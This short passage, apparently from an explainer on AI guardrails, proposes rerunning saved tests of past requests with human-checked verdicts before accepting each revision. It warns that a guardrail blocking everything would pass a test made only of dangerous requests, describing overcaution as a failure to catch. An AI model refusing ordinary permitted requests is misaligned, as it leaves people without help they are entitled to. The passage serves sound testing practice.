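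As with the loader, developers could rerun saved tests before accepting each revision. The tests would be past requests with verdicts that people have checked. They need to include plenty of safe requests, since a guardrail that blocks everything would pass a test made only of dangerous ones.
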